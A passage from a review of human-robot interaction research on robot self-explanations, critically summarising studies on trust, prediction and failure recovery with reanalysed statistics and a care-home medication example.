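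The typical child chose the goal in six of nine cases (67 per cent) and the typical adult in seven (78 per cent). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it amounts to one choice, and each group had 19 people. Kaptein suggests that adults like to know the purpose of what someone is teaching them, or that children were more motivated to see things from the robot's point of view.

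The two studies used "goal" to mean different things, so they do not really conflict. Wang and colleagues tested the overall goal of the task, while Kaptein's robot gave the immediate purpose of each action. A listener learns something from "I want to teach Jimmy to cope" that they would not learn from "I am clearing away the cups". Kaptein also cites earlier studies, two about fighting fires and one about cooking, in which people preferred goals if they knew the subject and beliefs if they did not. The families at the camp knew a lot about diabetes. A care home resident knows what lunch is for but may know nothing about the robot's battery, so she probably needs to be told the circumstances. A designer would do better to consider what the listener already knows than to choose goals or beliefs for everyone.

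### How appearance changes the expected answer

A robot's appearance may affect the kind of explanation people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. The robots were a one-armed Toyota machine, a small humanoid called Nao, and Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. They score about 10, 46 and 97 on a published scale of human likeness from 0 to 100. Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from that robot for each one, for a total of 1,800 explanations.

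Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as mind-related if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. These made up 64 per cent of explanations for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. The correlation with appearance was weak (0.18, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers did not correct for the many correlations they tested. There was only one robot at each level, so other differences between the three robots could also explain the result.

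The high figure for the Toyota robot depends partly on a broad definition of "mind-related". "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived the fridge, although an engineer could say the same of a sensor. Only four explanations mentioned a feeling. By contrast, 38 of the questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected were about the robot's emotions. People may ask a robot about its feelings without expecting it to give them as reasons for what it does.

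Participants were less likely to expect a more human-like robot to answer that a user had told it to do the task. If people don't readily think of a human-like robot as following orders, its designers have more reason to make it name the person who gave the order. However, Kopecka and Such asked only what answers people would expect, and they note that people might prefer other answers or find them more useful.

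### Whether the robot should wait to be asked

Proactive explanations are most justified after a failure or a surprise, when most people in these studies wanted to know why. People cannot ask about a failure they have not noticed. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 online participants three videos each of a robot failing to put a screw in a tray in a factory setting. In one video, the robot said only that it could not complete its task, and in another it named the step that had failed. In the third, it checked conditions as it worked and spoke as soon as it found a problem that would stop it, such as an empty box of screws.

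Among the participants, 127 preferred the early warning, 49 preferred to hear which step had failed, and 7 preferred the bare statement. When the tray was out of reach, 81 per cent identified the cause after the early warning, compared with 39 per cent after hearing the failed step and 33 per cent after the bare statement. But the early warning also explained the cause more fully, so participants may have preferred it more for the information than for the timing. The robot spoke unasked in all three videos, so the study did not test whether people would rather press a button.

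The case for waiting to be asked is strongest when the robot is working normally. The 2024 video survey found least support for explaining "why" after an ordinary success, and a robot that explained every step of the washing-up would soon become a nuisance. A robot also cannot guess which of a dozen kinds of question a resident has in mind, such as how long the job will take or whether the cat was frightened. The simplest way to find out is to let the resident ask.

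A robot could combine the two methods by giving a short reason when it fails or departs from its routine, and answering questions at any other time. The woman at lunch would hear "My battery is low, I'll be back in twenty minutes" as the robot turned to leave, and could press the button if she missed it. This arrangement fits the surveys, but none of them tested it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task. It found that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance, but a team hurrying to find survivors may have quite different needs from a resident waiting for her cutlery.

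### From a stated wish to a pressed button

None of these studies set out to recruit people who live in care homes. The average age was 32 in the study that collected the questions, 37 in Han and Yanco's and 43 in Kopecka and Such's. Most participants were volunteers who could comfortably read and answer an online questionnaire, which many people with dementia or poor eyesight could not do. Only the families at the diabetes camp had a robot in front of them. The other participants read a description or looked at a picture or video, and did not have to live with the robot or rely on it to bring their medication.

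The surveys also cannot show how often people would ask a robot questions. Wachowiak and colleagues required four questions after every scenario, even from participants who would have asked none. Their percentages show each type's share of those required questions, and would be the same whether participants would ask a real robot ten questions a day or one a month.

Ticking a survey box to say that a robot should explain itself takes little effort. At home, a resident has to find the handset, interrupt what she is doing and listen to the answer, and she may decide that it is not worth the trouble. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that people might begin by asking what a robot can do and later ask mainly about unusual behaviour. To test this, researchers would need to record over several months when residents press the explanation button and what the robot had just done. Someone who rates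 explanations as extremely important might press it every day for a week to hear the robot talk, and after that only when the robot makes a mistake.

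## Experiments on explanation and trust when the robot works normally

Surveys record what people say they want from a robot. To learn how explanations affect people, researchers have to give different people different explanations, or give some people none, and compare the results. Most have done this with a robot that works more or less properly. Separate experiments test how people react after a breakdown and whether they keep relying on a robot that is wrong.

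### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose the woman at lunch has just heard, "My battery was low, so I went to charge." Researchers could measure the effect on her in at least four ways, and any one measure could improve while the others stayed the same.

| Measure | How researchers take it | Why it might rise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | She agrees or disagrees with statements such as "I have confidence in this robot" | The voice is calm and friendly |
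| Satisfaction with the explanation | She rates how clear, complete and useful it was | The sentence is well put but doesn't tell her what counts as low |
| Prediction | She watches the robot in a new situation and says what it will do next | She learns that it leaves whenever its battery drops to 12 per cent, and thinks less of it |
| Task performance | They time her or count her mistakes | The robot tells her exactly what to do but not why |

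Researchers often also ask people to rate how well they understand the robot. These ratings show only how well people think they understand it, since someone who would fail the prediction test can still give herself the highest rating.

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to get a significant result by chance. With three independent comparisons and no real effect, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Researchers often report the size of a gain as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure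 of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### A guide dog that talks

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, fitted a four-legged robot with a harness handle and a loudspeaker and had it lead people along a corridor, past chairs and pedestrians. A language model received a list of the obstacles the camera had detected and, in two of the three versions, the planned route. It turned this into remarks of at most eight words, which the robot spoke every two or three seconds without being asked. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted people wearing eye masks. Each participant walked twice with each version and filled in a questionnaire after every walk.

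The best version described obstacles and the route every three seconds. It scored 3.81 out of 5 for trust, against 3.49 for a version that used more camera frames and spoke every two seconds. The p-value for this difference was 0.021, or 0.063 after correction for comparing three pairs of versions. Two gains on single trust questions also lost significance after correction. Participants rated the best version as more dependable than one that mentioned only obstacles (p = 0.047 before correction, 0.134 after) and as better at giving appropriate information (p = 0.031 before, 0.091 after).

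The evidence for a difference in satisfaction was slightly stronger. The best version scored 3.74 and the more talkative one 3.26, a difference that remained significant after correction (p = 0.038). The best version's lead over the obstacles-only version, which scored 3.30, did not remain significant after correction.

Young and colleagues describe the effects as high, with a *d* of 0.78 for trust. They divided the mean difference in trust by the standard deviation of the within-person differences, which was smaller than the standard deviation of the scores themselves. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.67 points, gives a *d* of roughly 0.5.

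Participants who liked the explanations more also tended to trust the robot more, with a correlation of 0.95. Young and colleagues take this to suggest that better explanations are critical for trust. But the same people answered both sets of questions after the same walk, and the trust questions covered how well the robot communicated, so the two scores would have been correlated to some extent anyway. Participants practised with a silent robot but rated only the talking ones, so the experiment can't show whether talking was better than silence.

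The two blind or visually impaired participants did not complain about the rapid remarks that the sighted ones found excessive. The average preference for the quieter robot therefore comes mainly from sighted people, who do not need such a robot. Both blind or visually impaired participants also said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". Yet the system sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and some participants had minor collisions with walls and beams that its camera software could not detect. If confident wording earns trust whether or not the content is right, a robot that admits uncertainty by saying "That may be why" could lose trust.

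### Full reasons, short reasons or none

In Winikoff's test of BDI explanations, participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and the third saw only what the system had done, with no explanation. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

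Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median scores for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. The p-values were 0.009 and 0.042, and the second would not be significant after correcting for testing two systems. The group with no explanation scored 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. A short explanation may have harmed trust less than a long one.

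Participants also said whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, those who had read a full explanation were less convinced than those who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). These p-values are corrected for comparing three groups but not for testing six situations, and they would no longer be significant if multiplied by six. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. That is plausible, since a reader given six reasons may doubt any of them.

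In one situation the robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive explanation gave the reason for using a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because tossing had never occurred to them. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative, which they could do with a spoken explanation button but not in a written questionnaire.

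An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 online participants a robot's route on three maps, each with seven kinds of explanation. Participants gave lower ratings for understanding and trust when the robot explained only its most important turns than when it listed every turn, although the shorter list was quicker to read. A reason such as "because it leads to the shortest route" clearly raised trust, while "because it leads to the most flexible future route" hardly raised it.

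The studies may conflict because their designs differed. Chen and colleagues' participants saw all the explanations, so the short one could look incomplete beside the long one. Each of Winikoff's groups saw only one kind while rating trust. When participants later compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the full explanation in two situations and the contrastive one in two others. A resident at home hears one answer at a time, which is closer to Winikoff's design.

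The studies also measured trust differently. Winikoff asked about trust in the system, while Chen and colleagues asked whether people trusted that the information was correct. Chen and colleagues' comparison with no explanation is therefore hard to interpret, because participants in that condition had no information to judge. They also analysed about 2,100 ratings as if each came from a different person, so their very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

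### How much to say, and when

A robot can also give the same information all at once or bit by bit. In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) tested this with 60 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Each student sat at a screen and guided a robot through a mock clinic with three patients. The robot drove itself until it met an obstacle, then handed over the steering and told the student how to get round it.

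| Level | What the robot told the student | When |
|---|---|---|
| High | Each movement separately: "Turn left 90 degrees", then "Move forward" | As each one came up |
| Medium | Movements in groups: "Turn left and move forward" | As each group came up |
| Low | All the turns in one sentence | Once, before starting |

Every student tried all three levels. Half had 70 seconds to pass each obstacle and half had no limit. The low level did worst on every measure in both groups, including trust, time and collisions, and these differences remained significant after correction. The medium and low levels gave similar amounts of detail, so their timing probably made most of the difference, because few people can remember four turns while steering.

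Without a time limit, students with the high level had fewer collisions (p = 0.025), made fewer wrong movements (p = 0.003) and asked the experimenter for help less often (p = 0.044) than students with the medium level. But they were not significantly faster, and their trust was not significantly higher (p = 0.076). With a time limit, the two levels did not differ significantly on any measure.

The messages that Kumar and colleagues call explanations are mostly steering instructions. A reason would be "There is a trolley in front of me and I can't get past on the left." The experiment is good evidence for delivering instructions step by step, but it is much less useful for deciding how a robot should answer a resident who asks why it stopped.

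### Better predictions without more trust

The clearest test of prediction used a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening the bottle and one of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw a live display, which showed one group the robot's planned steps, another the forces on its gripper, and the third both. The last group read a short summary at the end, which said, for example, that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

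Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Next they watched a new attempt with no display and predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

Edmonds and colleagues report uncorrected p-values. The bracketed values in the table are multiplied by four to correct for the four comparisons with the group that saw only videos. The effect sizes are calculated from the published *t* statistics as *d* = *t* × √(2/30).

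| Compared with videos only | Trust rating | Predicting the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and forces | *d* = 0.63, p = 0.019 (0.076) | *d* = 0.85, p = 0.002 (0.008) |
| Steps | *d* = 0.59, p = 0.027 (0.108) | *d* = 0.77, p = 0.004 (0.016) |
| Forces | Not significant | Not significant |
| Written summary | Not significant | *d* = 0.55, p = 0.036 (0.144) |

After correction, the two displays that showed the robot's steps still improved prediction, but no display clearly raised trust. People who read the summary trusted the robot about as much as people who saw only the videos, although they may have predicted its behaviour slightly better. The summary result is more relevant to an explanation button, because a spoken answer after the event resembles the summary more than the live display.

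Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Prediction and trust are better measured separately, because someone who has noticed that the robot forgets to push the cap can predict its next failure but has good reason not to trust it with her tablets.

### Does a robot that explains itself seem alive?

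One objection to the button was that hearing a robot's reasons would encourage people to believe it has a mind. Two experiments lend this some support. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a harder version of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves while the other only announced them. In the third, neither explained. After each of three videos, participants bet on the winner.

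Explaining did not make a robot seem significantly more competent, intelligent or safe. In the two groups where one robot explained, that robot received 90 of 183 bets, or 49 per cent. Colour, voice or seat seems to have mattered more. When neither robot explained, 57 of 93 bets went to the red one, although both used the same program.

The explaining robots seemed livelier than the blue robots that did not explain, averaging 15.7 and 15.3 on a scale of how alive a robot seems, compared with 12.4 and 12.1. But they did not differ significantly from the red robots that did not explain. No two robots differed significantly in human-likeness, and a difference appeared only when Ambsdorf and colleagues pooled all the explaining robots and compared them with the opponents that only announced their moves (p = 0.043).

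The explanations were not faithful either. A neural network chose each move, and a separate program then searched 12 hand-written rules for one that would justify it. The explanations that made a robot seem livelier to participants therefore gave reasons that had played no part in its decisions.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson used a display of a small robot's real decisions in an experiment that one of the team described in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The robot wandered round a room looking for people, flashed its lights and wiggled when it found one, and sometimes went to sleep in a corner to save its battery. The team showed 22 people a video of it and asked what it was doing and why. Several thought it was trying to throw something into a bucket, and others wondered whether it would finish an abstract picture in the room.

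A second, very similar group watched the same video beside a live display of the robot's decisions. They understood the robot much better, but were twice as sure that it was "thinking". They did not rate it as noticeably more intelligent. The article does not give the figures behind these comparisons, and the groups were so small that the results could be quite uncertain.

The team found the result encouraging because it suggested that a robot could be open about its workings and still engage people. The result fits less well with the British rule that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, which the team cites with approval in the same article. How far the two conflict largely depends on what the viewers meant by "thinking". The word is a reasonable description of a program that visibly weighs one action against another, and it need not mean that they took the robot for a conscious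 being.

Neither experiment separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of communicating more. Ambsdorf and colleagues point out that their explaining robot talked more than its opponent, which may be enough to make it seem lively. A fairer test would have the other robot say as many words about something else, such as the score. Researchers could also compare wordings such as "I wanted to charge" and "The battery is at 12 per cent" to find out whether a robot can give reasons without seeming to have wishes.

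### When the user has to ask

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which explanation participants received. These experiments show how an explanation affects someone who hears it, but an explanation button works only if the user wants to know something, asks, and gets an answer to that question. A research group in Bielefeld has tried similar explanations both ways, chosen by the researchers and requested by the user.

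In an online study from 2020, 97 people watched six videos of a social robot doing surprising things and heard it explain each one. Stange and Kopp report in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* that the explanations made every behaviour more understandable except the one that was already the clearest. Three of the four behaviours that viewers had disliked also became more acceptable. The explanations made no significant difference to how much people liked the behaviours they already approved of.

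The group then built the explanations into a real robot. In *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (Stange, Hassan and colleagues, 2022), 11 people each spent about seven minutes alone with a Pepper robot in a laboratory furnished as a living room. The robot had internal "needs", numbers that rose and fell and determined what it did. If someone asked why, it filled in a template such as "I wanted to [do something], because my need for [something] was high." The researchers told participants to find out the reasons for the robot's behaviour and said they could ask it.

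The participants made 29 requests between them, or fewer than three each.

| What happened to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| The robot did not recognise it | 13 |
| The robot replied that it was doing nothing or had no goal | 9 |
| The robot explained its current behaviour | 7 |

Only about one request in four produced an explanation. People often asked because the robot had just driven away from them. A direct command had triggered that movement, bypassing the part of the program that recorded reasons, so the explanation program had no record of it. The researchers count the nine replies of "I am currently doing nothing" as correct but unhelpful, though a person who has just watched the robot drive off might well call them false.

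Participants found the robot's words easy to understand (5.27 out of 7) but rated the explanations only 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for helping them see why it had behaved as it did. The study had no comparison group, so Stange and colleagues cannot say whether being able to ask changed anyone's trust. Stange and Kopp later reported that participants were hesitant to ask even though they had been instructed to, which suggests that an explanation button can fail because people are reluctant to use it, before trust becomes relevant.

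A proper test of a button would also be harder to run. Comparing people who press it with people who don't would mislead, because those who press it may already be more curious or more worried. Researchers would have to give the button to some people at random, then compare everyone who had it, including those who never pressed it, with everyone who didn't. Suppose hearing an explanation raises trust by a *d* of 0.6, but only three in ten people press the button. The average gain across the group is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. That is about 44 per group if everyone hears the explanation and nearly 500 if only three in ten do.

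### What moves and what does not

Only some of these experiments compared an explanation with none. Their results suggest that understanding improves more reliably than trust.

| Outcome | Change with an explanation, compared with none |
|---|---|
| How understandable people say the robot is | Up for five of six behaviours (Stange and Kopp) |
| Tested understanding or prediction | Up with live displays of the robot's decisions (Edmonds and colleagues; The Conversation) |
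| Trust | No significant change (Winikoff); up with two live displays, but not after correction (Edmonds and colleagues) |
| Perceived competence | No significant change (Ambsdorf and colleagues) |
| Seeming alive or thinking | Up, though not in every comparison (Ambsdorf and colleagues; The Conversation) |
| Task performance | Not known from these experiments |

Bauer and colleagues cite work by Yuan and others in which a robot's explanations did not always improve people's understanding or decisions. The missing result for task performance is a serious gap, because a care home would presumably buy the feature to help residents and staff get things done.

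The people in these experiments were also mostly young. Two of Winikoff's 104 participants were 65 or over, 11 of Ambsdorf's 92 were over 40, and everyone who talked to the Pepper robot was between 23 and 34. Like most people in the surveys, those who only read about a robot or watched a video had nothing at stake. People's existing attitudes also mattered. In Winikoff's data, general trust in technology correlated with trust in the pancake robot at 0.52, so if one group happened to include more enthusiasts, its higher trust could easily be mistaken for an effect of better explanations.

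Most of these experiments took place within a single session, and the effect of an explanation may not last much longer. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot over repeated trials while doing a second task, so the researchers could detect changes in trust without asking. An explanation affected trust at first, but after several trials the people who had received one trusted the robot as much as the others did. The participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes. A questionnaire at the end of one short visit could therefore record a gain that would disappear after a few more encounters, or miss a change that had already taken place.

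## Experiments on explanation after a failure or a refusal

A user is most likely to press an explanation button when the robot has failed or refused to do something. People who watched a robot fail to hand over a cup wanted an explanation no matter what gestures it made. After a failure, the user also has to decide whether to wait, help the robot, do the job herself or call someone.

Suppose a robot stops in the hall while carrying a resident's tea. "I'm sorry, I'll be quicker next time" may restore her trust, but it doesn't explain the problem. "My wheel is caught on the rug" lets her free it. "My wheel catches on this rug about once a week" also helps her judge whether it will happen again, but may well lower her trust. Most experiments measure trust, several measure whether people can fix the problem, and hardly any measure whether people can tell if it will recur.

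### Repair with and without reasons

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, tested how people judge a robot that cannot do as it was told and finds a way round the problem, which the paper calls a repair. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six short stories about a household robot. In one story, a user asks the robot to put the shopping on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it to keep off the counter because of wet paint. The robot either does nothing and says nothing, or puts the shopping on the kitchen table and gives one of three explanations. Each participant saw all four versions of one story in random order, then said whether the robot's action was appropriate and its explanation helpful.

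| What the robot did and said | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing, said nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, with the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with the reasons for the conflict and for the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher in all three repair versions than when the robot did nothing, and higher with either of the detailed explanations than with the brief one. The published test statistic for trust gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

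share of variation = (3 × 79.59) / (3 × 79.59 + 467.5) ≈ 0.34

The version of the story therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in trust and about 40% of the variation in satisfaction, leaving aside differences between people and between stories. By convention, anything above 14% is large.

The repair and the explanation both contributed, but the online study can only partly separate their effects because the robot never made a repair without explaining it. The share of participants who called the robot's action appropriate rose by 51.9 percentage points from the first version to the last. The repair and a brief explanation, introduced together, added 22.9 points. Better reasons for the same repair added the other 29, so explanation accounts for more than half of the rise. This split applies to opinions of the robot's action and may not hold for trust. Participants saw all four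 versions, which probably made the silent, idle robot look worse than if they had seen it alone.

The brief explanation often failed because it raised a further question. One participant, told only that the request conflicted with existing rules, wrote, "but what rules? Why?"

Good reasons did not make a bad repair acceptable. In one story, the robot could not walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out, and 65 per cent of responses called this inappropriate. In another, it could not go outside to pick flowers for the dining room, so it took them from the living-room vase, and 51.9 per cent objected.

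Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to a laboratory, where a robot called Temi answered when they asked about its repairs. This study did include a repair with no explanation, but its results come from interviews with eight people per story, not measurements of trust. Five of the eight who considered a story about safety wanted the robot to stop and tell someone rather than attempt a repair by itself. When a mistake would do little harm, participants were happy with a short summary and the chance to ask for more, which is roughly what an explanation button offers.

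### When the robot refuses

A refusal can do more damage than a breakdown, because the user may doubt whether the robot is on her side. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Robots Say No*, using a computer game in which 38 people searched a burning building with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that it could not come yet because it first had to help someone leave the building. Both statements were true, but the players could not see the person it was helping. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both cases.

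Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. But by the end, players who had read it had regained about 98 per cent of the trust they lost, while the others had regained about half. The difference between the groups' final ratings was significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to being refused and consider the reason later.

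A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Trust fell from 70.6 to 64.2 in the "I'm busy" group (p = 0.047) and from 72.2 to 66.4 with the explanation (p = 0.090). The two falls are almost the same size, though Webb and colleagues treat only the first as significant. The messages also differed in tone and in what they implied, since "I'm busy" is curt, while "right now" and "first" in the longer message imply that the robot will come back. The comparison would have been fairer if the robot had refused politely and promised to return without saying why it was refusing.

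The result may not carry over to a home for several reasons. Saving a life is about the best reason a robot could have for refusing, whereas a domestic robot is more likely to refuse because of a flat battery or a rule its owner never knew about. The players shared a goal with the robot, so its reason for refusing also served their goal. A resident who needs help to reach the lavatory may not feel better on learning that the robot is helping someone down the corridor. The players waited half a minute, were in no danger and had a median age of 31. They also had to keep using the robot to finish the game, so they saw it cooperate again, whereas a resident who no longer trusts her robot can stop asking it for help.

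### Finding the fault and fixing it

Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people deal with a fault more directly than they can measure trust, by checking whether people identify the cause and choose the right remedy. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, used a simulated robot meant to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away. The researchers analysed the answers of 70 people, who first diagnosed six failures without help and then 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

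| What the explanation contained | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| The failed step | The robot could not find the object. |
| The failed step and its cause | It could not find the object because something was hiding it. |
| The last successful step and the failed step | It finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| All of these | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something was hiding it. |

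People who heard the cause of a failure improved more at diagnosis than those who heard only about steps (p = 0.014) or heard nothing (p = 0.001). They also improved more at choosing the remedy than people who heard no explanation (p = 0.007). People given the fullest explanation did best overall, and it was especially useful for faults inside the robot that the pictures did not show. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, and participants learned their score after every failure, feedback that a resident would not get.

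An explanation that omits the cause of a failure can mislead people. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted the same set of explanations for a simulated inspection robot and analysed 238 responses. Participants diagnosed each failure from a video, read the robot's explanation and diagnosed it again. When the robot recounted its steps without giving a cause, such as a low battery, people became significantly more confident, but their diagnoses became slightly less accurate, if they changed at all. When the robot recounted its steps and gave the cause, both confidence and accuracy rose. This version also earned more trust than one that stated only the robot's goal.

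Even a true account of the failed step can lead people to the wrong cause. In one of LeMasurier and colleagues' videos, a robot could not pick up a screw because the box was empty. When the robot said only that it had failed, 24 per cent of viewers identified the cause. When it added that it could not detect a screw, 38 per cent did, but 52 per cent believed that the box held screws the robot could not see. Someone who believed that might adjust the lighting instead of refilling the box. When the robot named the cause in advance, 63 per cent identified it. Trust rose across the three conditions, from 3.66 to 4.08 to 4.47 on a seven-point scale.

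People in these studies chose answers on a screen, but in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people filled a shelf alongside a real robot, which failed with nine of the 16 objects. When the robot could not grasp an object, everyone knew to hand it over, whatever the robot said. The explanation mattered much more when the correct place on the shelf was out of the robot's reach. In the first round, 2 of 11 people who heard only "I can't place the object" and "Place it for me" put the object in the right place, compared with 20 of 33 who heard the fullest explanation.

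The fullest version gave a reason and also asked the person to use the part of the shelf that the robot could not reach, while the shortest named no location. Khanna and colleagues think that some people understood the failure but wrongly put the object on the upper shelf. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer instruction. A longer version did not always help. When an object was too heavy, 9 of 11 people solved the problem after the short version, 6 of 11 after a medium one that added the cause, and 32 of 33 after the fullest.

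Speech seems to be the right medium for these explanations. Ngo (2024) compared ways for a robot to explain its failed attempts to move blocks. People who met the robot in person preferred speech to head and arm movements.

### Fixed sentences or generated ones

Engineers can write a sentence for each fault in advance or have a program compose one. LeMasurier and colleagues filled templates with the names of steps in the robot's program. This was reliable but produced clumsy sentences such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". They planned to compare the templates with explanations from a language model.

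Das and colleagues had already tested something similar with a much smaller neural network, which composed explanations word by word from data about the robot's state. They trained it on failures in a kitchen and tested it on failures in an office. In a study with 41 people, its explanations helped participants diagnose failures about as much as handwritten ones did. Handwritten explanations also made participants significantly better at choosing a remedy than no explanation did (p = 0.038), but the improvement from generated explanations was just short of significance (p = 0.060).

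The user study showed participants the method at its best, because the researchers used the version of the network that had done best on the office failures. Averaged over ten trained versions, the network gave the correct explanation in about 82 per cent of cases. It tended to confuse an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, and a person who believed the wrong explanation would move the wrong thing. Fixed sentences are safer for a robot with a short list of known faults, such as a medicine trolley, provided that the robot has diagnosed the fault correctly.

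### Apologies, promises and repeated failures

A robot can try to repair trust after a failure by apologising for the harm, promising to do better, or explaining the cause. Webb and colleagues cite a review that found mixed results in experiments on these strategies and on denial. They describe an experiment in which Esterwood and Robert tested all four on people whose robot failed repeatedly. None of the strategies restored trust to its original level, possibly because the next failure came too soon.

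The best strategy for repairing trust seems to depend on what the user thinks went wrong. Webb and colleagues report that Sebo and others found an apology helpful when people blamed the robot's lack of skill. Bai and Chen compared several explanations for why a robot had gone against a person's directions. Blaming something outside the robot repaired trust most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. Judging explanations by trust alone would therefore favour excuses, whether or not they were true.

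The evidence conflicts on whether explanations help after serious failures. According to Khanna and colleagues, Correia and others found that justifying a failure reduced the damage to trust when the consequences were less significant. Lee and colleagues cite Melsión and others as finding that explanations are more effective when the stakes are high. Until this conflict is resolved, a care home cannot rely on an explanation to restore trust after a serious failure such as a missed dose of medication.

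A robot may regain trust by succeeding again, without explaining its failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and bet on either its next attempt or a fair coin, with $2 of their pay at stake. Those who bet on the robot presumably expected it to succeed more than half the time. Confidence fell sharply after slips and lapses (roughly, clumsy actions and forgotten steps) and less after mistakes, where the robot followed the wrong plan. Once the robot succeeded again, people returned to betting on it, whatever the type of failure. The same effect may explain why even the players who read "I'm busy" regained half their trust.

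Forgiveness of this kind is risky unless the fault has gone, and one successful delivery does not show that a loose wheel has been tightened. The robot can help by explaining whether the cause is still present. In Lee and colleagues' online study, about a quarter of the responses to the two detailed explanations mentioned learning what the robot could do and how to word later requests. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether these people could predict the next failure.

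In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded 41 people looking for supplies with a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency equipment, while the researchers made it fail in various ways. As the failures continued, participants became less confused but more frustrated. They strongly preferred the robot to recover by speaking rather than by lights or other signals alone.

Khanna and colleagues recommend shortening the explanation once the user has heard it, but their results are a reason for caution. By the third round, 8 of 11 people who still heard the fullest version put objects in the right place when the robot could not reach. In two groups that had started with the fullest version and now heard the shortest, 2 of 11 and 4 of 11 did so. A robot can probably drop the history after a few repetitions, but it should keep the instruction.

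### An answer about missed tablets

Suppose a robot in a two-storey care home should bring a resident her tablets at eight in the evening. It calls the lift three times, and the lift does not come. At ten past eight she presses the explanation button on her handset. The robot could reply:

"I have not brought your eight o'clock tablets. The lift did not come when I called it, so I am still downstairs with the tablets locked in my drawer. Please press your call button and ask the nurse to bring them. If the lift is still not working tomorrow, I won't be able to bring your morning tablets either."

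| Part of the answer | What it does | What the robot must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| What was not done | Tells her that the robot has not delivered this dose | The delivery task and its status |
| The cause | Shows that the problem is not in her room | The three calls and the lack of a response |
| Where the tablets are | Saves the nurse a search | The robot's position and the state of the drawer |
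| What to do now | Gets her the dose safely | An instruction that the nursing staff approved in advance |
| Whether it may recur | Lets staff plan for the morning | The next delivery and its dependence on the lift |

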